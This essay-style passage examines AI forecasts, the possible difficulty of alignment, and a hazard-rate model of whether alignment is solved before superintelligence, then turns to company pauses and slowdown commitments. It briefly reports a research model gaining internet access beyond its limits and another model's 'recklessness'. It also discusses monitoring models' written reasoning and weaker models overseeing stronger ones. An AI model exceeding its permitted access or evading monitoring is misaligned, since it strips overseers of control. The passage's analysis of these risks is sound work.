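On October 24, 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year. They reached 94 per cent by September.

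This is a good reason to give the superforecasters' 2047 date less weight, since the same kind of forecaster has just been badly wrong in the same direction. It is a weaker reason to accept 2027, because Todd scored forecasts of revenue and test results, while the disputed step to ASI depends on things that are harder to score, such as judgement on fuzzy tasks. The forecasts also covered a single 18-month period, so they provide fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. One surprise about AI progress can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once.

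### How difficult alignment might be

Estimates of the time needed are much rarer, partly because researchers disagree about what kind of problem alignment is. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of its possible difficulty, labeled trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

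Rough estimates, most of them made by AI models, suggest what these labels could mean. Making steam engines reasonably safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. The Apollo programme and the rocketry it built on took about 3.5 million. People have spent perhaps 3,600 to 27,000 person-years on AI safety since 2001.

If alignment needs about as much work as steam engine safety did, the field may already have done a substantial part of it, but if it needs as much as Apollo, the field has done less than 1 per cent. AI could change how many years the work takes. A hundred thousand agents, each doing ten person-years of work a year, would match Apollo in three and a half years if they could work in parallel and somebody could check the results. P versus NP is difficult for a different reason. Mathematicians have spent only about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it, fewer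 than engineers spent on steam engines, but nobody knows which new idea would solve it. If alignment is like that, no amount of extra effort can guarantee a solution by a given date.

Some researchers think alignment is relatively easy. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he left his safety job because he expects current methods to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He found current models more aligned than he had expected, and he is optimistic about using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones.

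Their view deserves weight because earlier theories led people to expect worse behaviour from models this capable. But even Dalrymple's lower figure is a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, also says basic oversight methods have worked better than he expected, but he thinks many things start to fail once models are far beyond human ability. He estimates that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent.

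Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland doesn't believe developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research.

### Two targets for 2027

OpenAI's Superalignment team had until mid-2027 to meet the four-year target that Leike discussed on the AXRP podcast in July 2023. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that month, but dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. Leike, who was one of them, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

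About seven months before the deadline in its 2023 plan, OpenAI does not claim to be close to solving alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how training generalises and probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI still wants to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment, which was the main idea of the 2023 plan, but it has dropped the deadline.

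Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* gave Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He would also bet strongly that interpretability would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Anthropic seems likely to miss the 2027 goal, at least if he meant the start of the year. It did not foresee Mythos 5's recklessness, and examining the model's internal activity revealed little even afterwards.

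Two targets are a tiny sample, and companies often choose ambitious ones to motivate staff. OpenAI missed its target partly for organisational reasons, so the miss is weak evidence of how hard the research is. Still, it is worrying that most forecasters have expected AI abilities to arrive later than they did, while the two best-known targets for alignment were probably too early.

### A race between two dates

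A simple calculation illustrates how the two dates interact. Suppose ASI is equally likely to arrive at any moment, however long people have already waited, and the same is true of a solution to alignment. Suppose also that neither affects the other. If h is the yearly rate for ASI and s is the yearly rate for a solution, then

chance that alignment comes first = s ÷ (s + h)

Christiano's one-in-three chance within a year means that 1 − e^−h = 1/3, so the hazard rate h is about 0.41 per year. For a 90 per cent chance that alignment comes first, the rate of solving alignment, s, has to be nine times as large, or about 3.65 per year. The median time to a solution is then ln 2 ÷ 3.65, or 0.19 years (about ten weeks).

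The same formula works with medians. If the median wait is A years for ASI and B years for an alignment solution, the chance that alignment comes first is A ÷ (A + B). The table applies the formula to four of the forecasts, with an arbitrary five-year median for alignment in the third column.

| Forecast | Median wait for ASI at a constant rate | Chance that alignment comes first, if its median is five years | Median time to a solution needed for a 90% chance |
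|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 within a year (Christiano) | 1.7 years | 25% | 10 weeks |
| 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo's minimum) | 2.1 years | 30% | 12 weeks |
| 20% before 2029 (Erdil's maximum) | 6.5 years | 57% | 9 months |
| Median 2047 (superforecasters) | 20.5 years | 80% | 2.3 years |

The last row treats the superforecasters' milestone as ASI, which probably makes the wait too short. Even in that row, a 90 per cent chance of solving alignment before ASI arrives would require a median solution time of only about two years. A long wait makes success more likely, but slow alignment research would still be risky.

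Assuming constant rates distorts both the ASI forecasts and the estimates for solving alignment. It puts the median of Erdil's forecast in 2033, but Erdil's own median for full automation is 2040. It also implies that alignment could be solved tomorrow, which overstates the chances of a research programme that needs years of experiments. If alignment took exactly five years, it would come first only if ASI did not arrive in those five years. At Christiano's rate the chance of that is (2/3)⁵, or 13 per cent, about half the figure in the table.

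### When the same AI speeds up both

The least realistic assumption is that the two rates are independent. AI agents already work on both kinds of research, so a better agent raises h and s together. If it doubles both, everything happens sooner, but the chance that alignment comes first stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of h to s.

The ratio could easily get worse. Suppose the two rates are equal, so that alignment has an even chance, and new agents then make alignment research twice as fast and capability research four times as fast. The chance falls to 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or one in three, even though alignment research has sped up. The trials of automated research give some reason to expect this, because agents do best when their work can be scored, and capability research can be scored more reliably.

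Automation also makes very short deadlines more realistic than they sound. Ten weeks is hopeless for a field that moves at human speed, but if companies got ten years of progress in six months, and alignment research sped up just as much, ten weeks would contain almost four years of progress at the old pace. Researchers who expect ASI soon because they expect automation to work well should also expect faster alignment research. The parts that depend on people reading and judging results would not speed up as much.

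Alignment and capabilities research can also depend on each other. Pachocki's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models safer and was essential to the first AI assistants. Similarly, companies could monitor models' written reasoning only after they had built models that reason in writing. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, and expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. A lack of progress on alignment would then delay ASI, provided developers actually stop whenever they lose that confidence.

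### Moving the date

OpenAI briefly paused some of its AI development in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It then resumed with new restrictions, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

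Company leaders have also begun to call for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

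So far the commitments are small. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of future models. Anthropic is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, as he supposes, the waits would total 84 days.

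In the illustrative race, Christiano's rate for ASI and a five-year median for alignment give alignment a 25 per cent chance of coming first. A guaranteed delay would raise that chance, because alignment research could continue for a while with no risk that ASI arrives.

| Guaranteed delay | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 84 days | 28% |
| 5 years | 63% |
| 14.5 years | 90% |

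On these assumptions, Lifland's many years is a much better estimate than a few weeks. The table's figures also depend on alignment research continuing at the same rate during the delay. Research might slow without stronger models to study or to help with the work. But a delay would also let developers use safer methods that are now too expensive. Irving suggests that during a temporary pause they could use training algorithms that run two to ten times slower.

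Competition is the main obstacle to a long delay. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he does not think the research community should collectively accelerate this work greatly. Every company and country can reason the same way. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and everyone would lose the benefits. Lifland replies that America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown required, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without losing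 the race.

Irving is somewhat more hopeful about coordination. He thinks fewer than ten people, among them company heads and political leaders, could slow development substantially if they agreed. He also doubts that a pause would stop economic growth, because businesses have barely begun to learn how to use existing models and could keep learning for ten years. He complains that company heads will discuss only slowdowns that others join.

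If a company with poor security built a superintelligence and delayed using it, somebody might steal the system or the methods behind it and use them without waiting. Christiano argues that developers should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights and research secrets. He also doubts that companies' risk assessments would reveal problems in time.

Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing quickly is defence, since people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and protect against hostile agents. This supports using the best available models to fix vulnerabilities now. It is a weaker argument for racing to build models that nobody can yet align, because a defensive system that might itself go wrong adds to the danger.

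Any agreement would also need a way to measure what it limits. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's models improved enormously while their loss barely changed, so a limit on loss alone would hardly have slowed the company.

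Milestones for understanding and monitoring are even harder to define. A company can calculate a model's loss to several decimal places, but it has no comparable measure of how close it is to aligning a superintelligence. Without one, companies that agreed on when to stop would still have no good way to decide when to resume.
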